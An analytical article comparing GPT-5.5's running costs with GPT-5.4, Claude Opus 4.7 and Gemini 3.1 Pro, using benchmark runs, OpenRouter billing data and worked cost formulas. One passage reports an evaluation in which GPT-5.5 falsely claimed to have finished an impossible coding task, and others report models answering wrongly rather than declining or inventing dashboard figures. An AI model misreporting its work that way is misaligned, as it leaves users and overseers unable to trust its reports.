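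On easy tasks, extra reasoning can have almost no benefit. Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, tested GPT-5.4 on a task at Khan Academy, an education non-profit. The model read short conversations in which high-school students explained their answers to maths questions, and judged whether each student had met a given criterion. Frohn compared the model's 2,100 judgments on 900 conversations with the majority view of three trained human raters. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

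| GPT-5.4 effort | Agreement with human raters | Reasoning tokens per call | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.701 | 0 | $3.22 |
| Low | 0.760 | 42 | $3.95 |
| Medium | 0.759 | 96 | $4.79 |
| High | 0.763 | 188 | $6.12 |

Raising reasoning effort from none to low improved agreement by 0.059 and cost 23 percent more. Going from low to high cost another 55 percent and improved agreement by at most 0.004. Frohn concluded that higher effort on GPT-5.4 was not worth its cost for this work. GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller and cheaper model, reached 0.756 without any reasoning, at $0.95 per 1,000 calls.

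The study is a limited guide to GPT-5.5. Frohn did not test that model or the xhigh setting, estimated token use from only 20 conversations, and chose a task with yes-or-no judgments on short texts. A model has little to gain from a higher limit on a task that needs fewer than 200 reasoning tokens, and the problems in the Intelligence Index are much harder. Accuracy also tended to rise with effort across all five models in the study. Still, the result is a good reason to test a lower setting before paying for a higher one.

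Frohn's token counts also show that the 20 percent figure can be far too low for a simple, high-volume task. Each call sent about 1,030 tokens and, without reasoning, returned 43, so input accounted for 80 percent of the cost. If GPT-5.5 used 40 percent fewer output tokens on the same task, the cost would rise by 84 percent under the formula, from $3.22 to $5.92 per 1,000 calls. Even with no output, it would rise by 60 percent.

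The bill would rise further for a developer who relied on the default effort, which changed from none to medium. If GPT-5.5 at medium used as many tokens on this task as GPT-5.4 did at medium, the cost would nearly triple, from $3.22 to $9.58. Developers can avoid this increase by setting the effort explicitly.

### Did GPT-5.5 use fewer tokens because it did less work?

The benchmark scores are evidence that GPT-5.5 did not save tokens by leaving things out, at least on tasks with a clear definition of success. Terminal-Bench Hard gives no credit for a program that fails its tests, however few tokens it took, and GPT-5.5 had the highest score. Its score on τ²-Bench Telecom rose by 7 points. On OpenAI's three coding tests, it also scored higher while using fewer tokens.

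The largest gain on the index, 14 points on AA-Omniscience, is weaker evidence of efficiency because, according to Artificial Analysis, it came mostly from GPT-5.5 recalling more facts. A model that can recall an answer needs less reasoning to reach it, so better recall may also explain part of the token saving. But it wouldn't help a customer whose tasks depend on documents the model wasn't trained on.

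There is little sign that shorter reasoning made GPT-5.5 more careless with facts than GPT-5.4, though neither model was careful. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.5 answered 57 percent of questions correctly. When it did not know the answer, it gave a wrong one instead of declining 86 percent of the time, a modest improvement on GPT-5.4. BullshitBench consists of 100 plausible-sounding questions that make no sense. GPT-5.5 clearly objected to about 45 percent of them, roughly the same as GPT-5.4, according to Peter Gostev of Arena.ai, as reported by The Decoder. GPT-5.5 Pro, which does more reasoning, objected to only about 35 percent. Gostev attributed this to models often using the extra reasoning to justify the nonsense.

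Benchmarks are less informative about work that the instructions don't spell out. The SemiAnalysis engineer's complaint about narrow fixes concerns this kind of work, and so does a test by Kan and colleagues. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to build a dashboard for one of their data models, using an existing dashboard as an example. The example had a homepage with links to all its tabs. Opus copied the homepage, but GPT-5.5 left it out, though Kan and colleagues were sure it would have built one if asked.

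The same test also supports the opposite view. GPT-5.5's dashboard had much more accurate data, while many of Opus's numbers were made up. GPT-5.5 did the difficult part of the job better and skipped a part that the request only implied. Another engineer praised it for gathering a lot of context before making a change, which is also hard to reconcile with a general tendency to do less. These observations come from one company's engineers, who compared GPT-5.5 mainly with Claude and did not measure how often it left work unfinished.

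Michael Truell, the head of the coding-software company Cursor, said that GPT-5.5 "stays on task for significantly longer without stopping early" than GPT-5.4. His company had early access, and OpenAI chose the quotation for its announcement, so it carries less weight than an independent test would. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gave the models a programming task that was impossible to complete. GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29 percent of samples, up from 7 percent for GPT-5.4, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*. The test doesn't measure how often the model abandons tasks that are possible, but the result means that a customer can't take a short run and a confident report as proof that the work is done.

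Unfinished work can cancel the token saving. If GPT-5.5 completes the coding task in three calls, the bill is 41 cents. If the change turns out to be too narrow and the model needs two more calls of the same size, the bill rises to 62.5 cents, twice the cost of the five-call version on GPT-5.4. At a typical engineer's pay, the time the developer spends finding the problem costs far more than the extra 21 cents.

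## April 2026: cost per task against Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, its main rivals were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GPT-5.5 had the highest list prices of the three, but Opus 4.7 cost the most to run on the Intelligence Index. Gemini was the cheapest by both measures.

| Model and setting | List price (fresh / cached / output) | Index score | Cost of the run |
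|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | $5 / $0.50 / $30 | 60 | about $3,360 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | $5 / $0.50 / $30 | 57 | about $1,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | $5 / $0.50 / $25 | 57 | about $4,800 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | $2 / $0.20 / $12 | 57 | about $900 |

The scores and costs come from Artificial Analysis, except for the xhigh cost, which is the earlier estimate. Anthropic announced the Opus prices, and the cached rate follows from the 90 percent discount that OpenRouter's Summerville reports in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*. The Gemini prices come from *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of how models read legal documents.

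Each of Gemini's per-token prices is 40 percent of GPT-5.5's. At GPT-5.5's prices, Gemini's run would have cost $2,250, nearly twice as much as GPT-5.5's run at medium. Gemini was therefore cheaper at the same score only because Google charged less per token.

Models with the same overall score can also differ widely on individual tasks. GPT-5.5 came second to Gemini on three of Artificial Analysis's evaluations. But on GDPval-AA, the test of office work, GPT-5.5 at xhigh was about 470 Elo points ahead of Gemini and 30 ahead of Opus. By the standard Elo formula, which converts rating gaps into expected win rates, GPT-5.5's work would be preferred to Gemini's about 94 percent of the time and to Opus's about 54 percent. The Decoder likewise found Gemini better suited to everyday use and images than to coding and agents.

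### Matching the effort settings

Artificial Analysis pointed out that GPT-5.5 at medium matched Opus 4.7 at max for a quarter of the cost. The comparison favors GPT-5.5 because only Opus 4.7 was run at its top setting, and the last few points of score are expensive on any model, as GPT-5.5's xhigh run showed.

Anthropic also advises developers to start with high or xhigh effort, rather than max, for coding and agents. It added xhigh, which sits between high and max, with Opus 4.7. Artificial Analysis's launch comparison gave no costs for Opus at those levels, but it allows two closer matches. The unrounded Opus scores below come from *Claude Opus 4.7 (Non-reasoning, High Effort)* and *Claude Opus 4.7 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort)*, two pages on a site that republishes benchmark data.

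| Comparison | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Saving with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest settings | xhigh: 60 for $3,360 | max: 57.3 for $4,800 | 30% |
| Little or no reasoning | low: 50.8 for $500 | reasoning off: 51.8 for $1,000 | 50% |
| Same score | medium: 56.7 for $1,200 | max: 57.3 for $4,800 | 75% |

The 75 percent saving applies to a customer who needs a score of 57, if Opus can reach that score only at its max setting. If Opus scored 56 at a lower setting for half the money, most customers would accept the lost point, and the saving would fall to 50 percent.

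Caching would probably narrow the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 at the highest settings. The 102 million output tokens that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported for Opus on 17 April cost $2,550 at Opus's output price, which leaves about $2,250 of the $4,800 for input. GPT-5.5's input cost about $1,110. Both models' input was charged at the full rate. If 80 percent of it had come from the cache at a 90 percent discount, Opus's run would have cost about $3,180 and GPT-5.5's about $2,560, making GPT-5.5 20 percent cheaper instead of 30 percent.

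### OpenAI's claim about coding costs

OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 achieved leading results on the Coding Index, Artificial Analysis's composite score for programming, at half the cost of rival companies' top coding models. It didn't name the models or their effort settings, and it gave no dollar amounts.

Extra reasoning did not improve Opus's score on the Coding Index, which was 53.1 with reasoning off and 52.5 at the max setting. Both scores fit an average that gives Terminal-Bench Hard twice the weight of SciCode. At max, Opus did better on SciCode (54.5 percent against 50.1) but worse on Terminal-Bench Hard (51.5 against 54.5). Running the full Intelligence Index at max cost almost five times as much as running it with reasoning off. A comparison with Opus at max would therefore overstate what Claude customers needed to pay for the same coding results.

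GPT-5.5 could plausibly cost half as much as Opus, since that is within the range of savings on the full index. It is unlikely to cost half as much as Gemini, which cost about a quarter as much as GPT-5.5 at xhigh on the full index. Gemini scored close to Opus on Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the coding tests in OpenAI's announcement, with 68.5 percent to Opus's 69.4. GPT-5.5 scored 82.7 percent.

On SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, Opus 4.7 solved 64.3 percent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 58.6 percent. GPT-5.5 at high effort ranked ninth for web development on Arena.ai on 27 April, according to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*. Arena.ai's rankings are based on users' blind comparisons of models' work.

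### The hidden price rise in Opus 4.7

Anthropic kept Opus 4.7 at the same list price as Opus 4.6 but changed the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Anthropic said the same input could now produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the type of content. At the top of that range, text that used to cost $5 costs $6.75, which Kan and colleagues called an implicit price increase of 35 percent.

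Some early measurements were above Anthropic's range. According to The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6*, the developer Abhishek Ray found that Opus 4.7 used an average of 1.325 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6 for material from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 1.47 times as many for technical documentation.

Summerville studied how actual bills changed for OpenRouter customers who had mostly used Opus 4.6 and then switched to Opus 4.7, using a sample of more than one million requests. OpenRouter records the provider's token count and also its own, which treats every four ordinary characters as one token, whatever the model. This let Summerville separate the effect of the tokenizer from changes in what customers sent. The last column shows the change in cost per million tokens by OpenRouter's own count.

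| Prompt length in OpenRouter tokens | Increase in Anthropic's token count | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 45% | −1.6% |
| 2,000–10,000 | 42% | +27.2% |
| 10,000–25,000 | 34% | +25.2% |
| 25,000–50,000 | 32% | +21.3% |
| 50,000–128,000 | 32% | +11.9% |
| Over 128,000 | 33% | +15.3% |

Short prompts became slightly cheaper because Opus 4.7 answered them much more briefly, with a median of 114 OpenRouter tokens instead of 302. Summerville credited caching for the smaller cost increase on longer prompts, since 93 percent of the extra tokens in the longest group came from the cache. But caching alone can't explain it, because a tokenizer that produces a third more tokens of every kind raises the whole bill by a third, including the cached part. Costs rose by less, so customers were probably getting a larger share of their input from the cache than before, or sending longer prompts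 relative to the answers.

On 17 April, Artificial Analysis put the cost of running the Intelligence Index on Opus 4.7 at $4,406, 11 percent less than the $4,970 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 also scored 4 points higher. Output fell from 157 million tokens to 102 million, despite Anthropic's warning that the new model thinks more at higher effort levels, especially late in an agent's run. Anthropic's own coding test also showed a net saving in tokens.

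On the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 cost about 20 percent more to run than GPT-5.4, while Opus 4.7 cost 11 percent less than its own predecessor. The Decoder described GPT-5.5's increase as smaller than that of Opus 4.7, which it said used 35 to 40 percent more tokens. That range closely matches the change in token count for a fixed piece of text, whereas the 20 percent figure is the change in the cost of a benchmark run.

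### Why token counts can't be compared across companies

Each company uses its own tokenizer, so a million tokens from one model can contain much more text than a million from another. Token counts can also differ substantially between models from the same company. OpenRouter counts a prompt of 400,000 ordinary characters as 100,000 tokens. At the ratios Summerville found for prompts of that length, it is about 125,000 tokens on Opus 4.6 and 165,000 on Opus 4.7. At $5 per million, the fresh input costs 62.5 cents on Opus 4.6 and 82.5 cents on Opus 4.7.

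Token counts depend on the tokenizer, so it is hard to say how much less text GPT-5.5 wrote than Opus 4.7 in the Intelligence Index. Opus 4.7 generated 102 million output tokens and GPT-5.5 about 75 million. If Opus 4.7's new tokenizer produced 35 percent more tokens for the same text, its output would have been about 76 million tokens with Opus 4.6's tokenizer. The two models may therefore have written similar amounts of text, but the amounts could be quite different if OpenAI's tokenizer doesn't match Anthropic's old one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 57 million tokens are equally hard to interpret.

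List prices are also hard to compare between companies, because they are set per token and companies may count tokens differently. Cost per task avoids this problem because the bill already reflects the number of tokens the provider counted. List prices are safer to compare between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, provided that OpenAI used the same tokenizer for both.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that test abstract reasoning. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, reports a cost per task along with each score. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* gives the results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for much longer. Salis reports ARC Prize's figures for the two GPT-5.4 models. The last column shows the cost per task divided by the score.

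| Model | Score | Cost per task | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74.0% | $1.52 | $2.05 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 85.0% | $1.87 | $2.20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3% | $16.41 | $19.70 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 | $16.10 |

GPT-5.5 narrowly beat Deep Think, the previous leader, and cost 86 percent less. This is weak evidence about Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much cheaper model. Deep Think is more comparable to GPT-5.4 Pro, which cost even more.

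GPT-5.5 cost 23 percent more per task than GPT-5.4 in ARC Prize's tests. Since every token price doubled, GPT-5.5 must have used about 38 percent fewer tokens, weighted by price. The cost of running the Intelligence Index, a very different set of tests, rose by a similar amount, about 20 percent. This comparison assumes that ARC Prize also ran GPT-5.4 at xhigh, which Salis does not specify. Because GPT-5.5 also solved more puzzles, its cost per correct answer rose by only 7 percent.

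### How often the model with the lower price costs more

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are an example of what *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a price reversal, in which the model with the lower list price costs more to use. The paper compared every pair of eight reasoning models, one of which was GPT-5.4, on each of 12 sets of tasks, including maths, science questions, programming and agent work. In 32 percent of the 336 comparisons, the model with the lower list price had the higher total cost. Gemini 3 Flash, a small Google model, had a list price 80 percent below GPT-5.4's but cost 38 percent more across all the tasks.

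The list price in the study is the input price plus the output price, which is $35 for GPT-5.5, $30 for Opus 4.7 and $14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the Intelligence Index at the highest settings, GPT-5.5 cost less to run than Opus 4.7 despite its higher list price. In the other two pairings, the model with the higher list price also cost more to run.

Reversals happen mainly because models differ widely in how many reasoning tokens they use. In the first version of the study, which covered nine sets of tasks and no agents, Chen and colleagues found reversals in 21.8 percent of comparisons. Excluding reasoning tokens from the costs cut the number of reversals by 70 percent. On one competition maths problem, GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. Both got the right answer, but Flash cost about 2.5 times as much. For agents, the number of turns was another main cause,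 since one model could take ten times as many as another on the same task.

Reversals also depend on the tasks tested. The first version of the study found that Opus 4.6 cost $768 in total and Gemini 3.1 Pro $1,169, even though Opus's list price was about twice as high. On the Intelligence Index, Opus 4.6 cost more than five times as much as Gemini. Most of the difference in the study came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, on which Gemini cost $367 and Opus $41. Opus cost more on five of the nine sets. A customer with a different mix of tasks could easily get the opposite ranking.

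List prices still ranked the models correctly about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. Moon (2026) points out in *The Price of Thinking* that Chen and colleagues ran each model at only one reasoning setting and analysed cost separately from answer quality. A model could therefore count as cheaper because it gave up early.

Costs also vary between runs. Chen and colleagues found that the number of reasoning tokens used for the same question could vary by a factor of up to 9.7. Moon made 300 calls to Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on 30 competition maths problems, half with effort set to high and half with no setting, which Anthropic's documentation says also means high. The calls with effort set to high cost 15 percent more on average. A difference of that size between two models on a few dozen tasks is therefore weak evidence that one costs less than the other.

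### Wrong answers and cost per correct answer

Cost per correct answer does not distinguish wrong answers from refusals to answer. The distinction matters for GPT-5.5 because it rarely declined to answer. On AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and engineering, Artificial Analysis found a hallucination rate of 86 percent for GPT-5.5 at xhigh, compared with 36 percent for Opus 4.7 at max and 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

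The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partly wrong answers and refusals. GPT-5.5 answered 57 percent of questions correctly, so its hallucination rate of 86 percent applies to the remaining 43 percent, which means it answered 37 percent of all questions wrong.

The corresponding shares for the other two models can be calculated from their Omniscience Index scores (26 for Opus and 33 for Gemini), assuming that each score equals the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as GPT-5.5's score of 20 does. Some rows in the table do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

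| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 46% | 20% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% |

GPT-5.5 gave the most correct answers but was also wrong the most often. Leaving aside partly wrong answers, about 39 percent of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with about 30 percent for Opus and 29 percent for Gemini. The questions are deliberately hard, so the error rates would be much lower in most ordinary use.

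To include the damage from mistakes, let c be the API cost per question, a the share answered correctly, w the share answered wrongly and L the cost of dealing with one wrong answer. Then

full cost per correct answer = (c + w × L) ÷ a

If a question costs 3 cents on Opus and the models' costs have the same ratios as on the Intelligence Index, it would cost 2.1 cents on GPT-5.5 and about 0.6 cents on Gemini.

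| Model | API cost per correct answer | Full cost if each wrong answer costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 3.7 cents | 68 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 6.6 cents | 50 cents |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.0 cent | 41 cents |

On API costs alone, GPT-5.5 is 44 percent cheaper than Opus per correct answer. It loses that advantage once handling a wrong answer costs more than about 13 cents, which is about eight seconds of work for an employee who costs $60 an hour.

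However, this calculation treats refusals as free, which favours Opus. If the customer needs an answer to every question, someone has to research the 35 percent that Opus did not fully answer, a far larger share than GPT-5.5 leaves. Ignoring API costs, and treating partly wrong answers as refusals, Opus costs the customer less than GPT-5.5 only if a wrong answer costs at least 1.7 times as much as a refusal. For Gemini the threshold is about 1.1. A wrong answer in a legal filing could easily cost that much, especially if nobody notices it. For a developer who runs every suggestion through automated tests, a wrong answer and a refusal may cost about the same, and GPT-5.5's tendency to guess would then be an advantage.

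## May 2026: billing records that showed increases of 49 to 92 percent

On 4 May, OpenRouter published *GPT-5.5 Price Increase* (Summerville, 2026), a cost comparison based on what its customers had paid. It found that customers who had switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 paid 49 to 92 percent more per million tokens, depending on the length of their prompts. This result is compatible with the 20 percent increase that Artificial Analysis found, because OpenRouter measured the average price of a token and Artificial Analysis measured the cost of completing a fixed set of tests.

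### How OpenRouter compared the two models

Summerville reused the method of the earlier study of Claude Opus 4.7. The GPT-5.5 study covers users whose most-requested model was GPT-5.4 before the launch and GPT-5.5 after it. It compares their GPT-5.4 requests from 21 to 23 April with their GPT-5.5 requests from 25 to 28 April. It excludes 24 April, when GPT-5.5 reached the API, along with cancelled requests and any that included images, files, audio or video.

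The study groups requests by prompt length, measured in OpenRouter's own tokens of four ordinary characters each. According to Summerville, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 use tokenizers from the same family, so the comparison did not need the correction that Opus 4.7 required.

The first table shows the median length of the models' completions, meaning the text they returned for each request.

| Prompt length in OpenRouter tokens | GPT-5.4 median completion | GPT-5.5 median completion | Change |
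|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 121 | 129 | +7% |
| 2,000–10,000 | 140 | 213 | +52% |
| 10,000–25,000 | 211 | 143 | −32% |
| 25,000–50,000 | 185 | 150 | −19% |
| 50,000–128,000 | 188 | 136 | −28% |
| Over 128,000 | 215 | 143 | −34% |

The second shows the average cost per million OpenRouter tokens.

| Prompt length in OpenRouter tokens | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | $4.89 | $9.37 | +92% |
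| 2,000–10,000 | $2.25 | $3.81 | +69% |
| 10,000–25,000 | $1.42 | $2.15 | +51% |
| 25,000–50,000 | $1.02 | $1.65 | +62% |
| 50,000–128,000 | $0.74 | $1.10 | +49% |
| Over 128,000 | $0.71 | $1.31 | +85% |

Summerville concluded that shorter completions had offset part of the price increase for prompts over 10,000 tokens, but not for shorter prompts.

### What cost per million tokens leaves out

Cost per million tokens doesn't depend on how many tokens a task takes. If the mix of tokens stays the same, doubling prices raises it by 100 percent. It rises by less only if the mix becomes cheaper, with a larger share of cached input or a smaller share of output.

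The earlier five-call coding task shows how much this measure can differ from cost per task. On GPT-5.4, the task used 210,000 tokens and cost $0.31, or $1.49 per million tokens.

| Token use on GPT-5.5 | Total tokens | Cost of the task | Change in cost of the task | Cost per million tokens | Change in cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent less output | 206,000 | $0.505 | +62% | $2.45 | +65% |
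| 40 percent less of everything | 126,000 | $0.375 | +20% | $2.98 | +100% |
| Three calls instead of five | 111,000 | $0.4125 | +32% | $3.72 | +150% |

When only the output changes, the cost per task and the cost per million tokens change by nearly the same percentage. When the agent finishes in three calls, the task costs 32 percent more, but the cost per million tokens rises by 150 percent. The two calls it skips would have consisted mostly of cached input, the cheapest kind, so the remaining tokens are more expensive on average. An agent that becomes more efficient by making fewer calls therefore looks worse in OpenRouter's figures.

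The study therefore didn't test OpenAI's main claim, which was that GPT-5.5 needs fewer tokens to complete the same Codex tasks. Summerville interpreted this to mean that the model writes shorter completions for the same tasks. But it could also use fewer tokens per task by writing fewer completions, even if each one were no shorter. The study did not measure tokens per task, because OpenRouter's logs record individual requests and the study did not group them into tasks.

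### How much of the difference shorter completions explain

Summerville's explanation for the smaller increases doesn't fit the numbers well. Completions of 120 to 215 tokens are much shorter than most of the prompts, so they make up only a small part of the bill. The next table estimates how much the cost per million tokens would have risen if the only changes had been a doubling of OpenAI's prices and the change in median completion length that Summerville found. It assumes one typical prompt length for each group, because the study does not give averages.

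| Prompt length | Assumed typical prompt | Expected increase | Increase found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 1,000 | 103% | 92% |
| 2,000–10,000 | 5,000 | 116% | 69% |
| 10,000–25,000 | 17,000 | 92% | 51% |
| 25,000–50,000 | 37,000 | 97% | 62% |
| 50,000–128,000 | 80,000 | 97% | 49% |
| Over 128,000 | 150,000 | 98% | 85% |

In every group, the increase was smaller than completion length alone would predict. The gap is largest for prompts of 50,000 to 128,000 tokens, where shorter completions reduced the increase by about 3 percentage points and other factors reduced it by nearly 50.

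The group from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens had the strangest result. Its median completion grew by half, which should have raised the cost per million tokens by more than 100 percent, but the cost rose by only 69 percent. There are at least three possible explanations.

The first is caching. If the typical prompt was 5,000 tokens and the typical completion equalled the median, about 27 percent of the input must have come from the cache on GPT-5.4 to produce an average of $2.25, and about 51 percent on GPT-5.5 to produce $3.81. The share could have risen because users ran longer sessions with the new model and so sent the same text again more often. Summerville published cache figures in the Opus study but not in this one.

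A gap between the median and the mean could have the same effect. The bill depends on the mean, which a few very long completions can dominate. Suppose five completions on GPT-5.4 have 100, 120, 140, 200 and 2,000 tokens, and five on GPT-5.5 have 150, 180, 213, 250 and 1,000. The median rises from 140 to 213, as in the study, but the mean falls by 30 percent.

Hidden reasoning may also matter, because OpenRouter's completion lengths probably leave it out while the bills include it. If GPT-5.5 reasoned less per request, customers would have paid less per token that OpenRouter counted, even with longer visible answers. Developers who never set the reasoning effort would have paid more per counted token, because the default rose from none to medium.

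Completions shrank the most for prompts of more than 128,000 tokens, by 34 percent, but the cost of these requests still rose by 85 percent. The shorter completions saved little, mainly because the prompts were so large. With a prompt of 150,000 tokens, a 215-token completion makes up about 3 percent of the GPT-5.4 bill, so cutting it by a third saves about 1 percent. Customers in this group paid $0.71 per million tokens on GPT-5.4, less than a third of the price of fresh input, so most of their input came from the cache.

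The increase was only 49 percent in the next group down, with prompts of 50,000 to 128,000 tokens. Caching alone would explain the difference if that group's cached share had grown from about 80 to 88 percent, while the longest group's grew only from about 80 to 83 percent. At such high rates, small changes in caching change the average price a lot, because an uncached token costs ten times as much as a cached one. The longest group also has no upper limit, so it includes requests subject to OpenAI's surcharge above 272,000 tokens. If those requests made up a larger share of the total after the switch, they would have raised the average.

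In the Opus study, Summerville found that fewer than 10 percent of requests with prompts under 2,000 tokens used the cache. GPT-5.5 customers who sent prompts this short had almost no cached input and received slightly longer completions, so their costs nearly doubled.

### Weaknesses in the design

The study follows the same users but did not hold their tasks constant. Summerville says it compares the "same workflows", which can't be confirmed from the logs. People often try a new model on work the old one failed at, and they may change how they write their prompts. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured coding agents' token use under different task descriptions and found that careful descriptions can substantially reduce it for some tasks. Rewriting instructions for GPT-5.5 could therefore have changed a user's bill on its own.

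The two periods were also short and covered different days of the week. The GPT-5.4 requests came from a Tuesday through Thursday, while the GPT-5.5 requests came from a Saturday through Tuesday, so half of the GPT-5.5 period was a weekend. Companies' staff probably sent fewer requests on the weekend, so a larger share came from hobbyists and automated jobs, whose prompts and caching may be different. Grouping by prompt length removes only some of that difference.

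The results cover the first days of use by customers who chose to switch within four days. They exclude customers who tried GPT-5.5, found it too expensive and went back to GPT-5.4, as well as companies that wait weeks before changing models. Those who switched were using software and instructions written for GPT-5.4, and some may later have lowered the reasoning effort or improved their caching. Costs could have risen or fallen after those first days.

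Summerville also doesn't say how many users or requests the study covers. Without that number, it's hard to know whether the difference between 49 and 62 percent in neighbouring groups is meaningful. The logs also don't measure quality. If GPT-5.5 solved a problem on the first request and GPT-5.4 needed three, OpenRouter would count one successful request and three unrelated ones.

The main finding still holds. OpenAI doubled its prices, and customers' bills per token rose by 49 to 92 percent, less than the price increase in every group. No plausible sampling error would reduce a 92 percent increase on short prompts to 20 percent.

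### Reconciling the result with the 20 percent figure

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor* contrasted OpenRouter's result with the "only" 20 percent from Artificial Analysis, noting that the lower figure came from benchmarks rather than real tasks. The two studies do differ in this way, but the choice of measure matters more.

Applying OpenRouter's measure, cost per million tokens, to Artificial Analysis's benchmark run shows how much it can differ from the change in total cost. By the earlier estimates, GPT-5.4 used about 515 million input and output tokens on the Intelligence Index and cost $2,800, or $5.44 per million. GPT-5.5 used about 297 million and cost $3,360, or $11.31 per million. The cost per million tokens rose by about 108 percent, while the total cost rose by 20 percent. The 108 percent increase is larger than the one OpenRouter reported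 for any of its own groups.

Going from OpenRouter's figures to a cost per task requires one more number, the change in tokens per task:

change in cost per task = change in cost per token × change in tokens per task

where each change is a ratio of new to old. A customer whose cost per million tokens rose by 49 percent would pay 20 percent more per task if GPT-5.5 used 19 percent fewer tokens, and would break even with 33 percent fewer. With an increase of 92 percent, the customer would need 38 percent fewer tokens to pay 20 percent more and 48 percent fewer to break even.

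The number of tokens per task can't fall much in simple, high-volume work, such as judging students' answers at Khan Academy. OpenRouter's figures for short prompts are the better guide for this kind of work, and a company can expect its bill to nearly double.

The 20 percent figure applies best to hard problems at xhigh effort, where reasoning makes up most of the bill and GPT-5.5 does much less of it. It is also a rough guide to costs when an agent can finish in fewer calls, although good caching reduces those savings. A company running coding agents can't rely on either figure, because its costs depend on its mix of tokens and the number of calls each job takes.

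### Tests with the same tasks for both models

Several groups have run the two models on identical tasks, mostly coding, and published the costs. GPT-5.5 had already cost 23 percent more per task than GPT-5.4 on ARC Prize's puzzles. The table compares the two models on four coding and command-line tests.

| Test | Tasks | GPT-5.4 cost per task | GPT-5.5 cost per task | Change per task | Change per solved task |
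|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | not stated | about $1.00 | about $1.40 | +40% | |
| DeepSWE, version 1 | 113 | $4.38 | $6.61 | +51% | +21% |
| DeepSWE, version 1.1 | 113 | $5.65 | $7.23 | +28% | −1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (Vals AI) | 500 | $0.80 | $1.36 | +70% | +61% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 46 | $25.77 | $21.00 | −19% | |

Superconductor, which sells software for running coding agents, tested the models at release on tickets from its own Ruby on Rails codebase, judging them against changes its engineers had approved. With both models at high effort, Superconductor's *GPT-5.5 is out, and it's the new quality-per-dollar leader* gives GPT-5.5 a quality score of about 0.75 and GPT-5.4 about 0.71. GPT-5.4 cost about 40 cents less per ticket and delivered more quality per dollar, which seems to contradict the title. The costs also look noisy, since GPT-5.5 cost more at medium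 effort ($1.85) than at high ($1.40) or xhigh ($1.65).

DeepSWE (2026) is a benchmark from the startup Datacurve, whose staff wrote the tasks from scratch so that models could not have seen the solutions in training. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, each model attempts every task four times with the same agent program, mini-SWE-agent. Datacurve ran both models at xhigh. In DeepSWE's first version, GPT-5.5 solved 70 percent of the tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 56 percent. GPT-5.5 averaged 47,000 output tokens per task, 34 percent fewer than GPT-5.4's 71,000.

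VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported median costs of $5.80 for GPT-5.5 and $3.30 for GPT-5.4, an increase of 76 percent, compared with 51 percent for the mean. GPT-5.4 had more unusually expensive runs, which raised its mean well above its median. A customer pays for all the runs, so the mean is the right number for a budget. A gap between median and mean might explain OpenRouter's odd result, and these figures show that such gaps occur in practice.

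According to DeepSWE, Datacurve released version 1.1 in June, with changes that included repairing outdated software dependencies and removing unreliable tests from some tasks. GPT-5.4's average cost rose by 29 percent, although its output stayed at 71,000 tokens, so the extra cost must have come from input. GPT-5.5's cost rose by only 9 percent, so it now cost 28 percent more than GPT-5.4, down from 51 percent more. GPT-5.5 solved 67 percent of the tasks, plus or minus 6 points, and GPT-5.4 solved 52 percent, so the two cost about the same per solved task.

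The version 1.1 figures also show that GPT-5.5's savings at constant prices came mainly from input, which makes up about four-fifths of either model's bill at standard prices. GPT-5.5 spent about $5.85 per task on input and GPT-5.4 about $4.59, but input prices had doubled, so GPT-5.5's input spending was 36 percent lower at constant prices. GPT-5.5 also took more steps, 82 on average compared with 70, so it must have read less text per step or got more of it from the cache.

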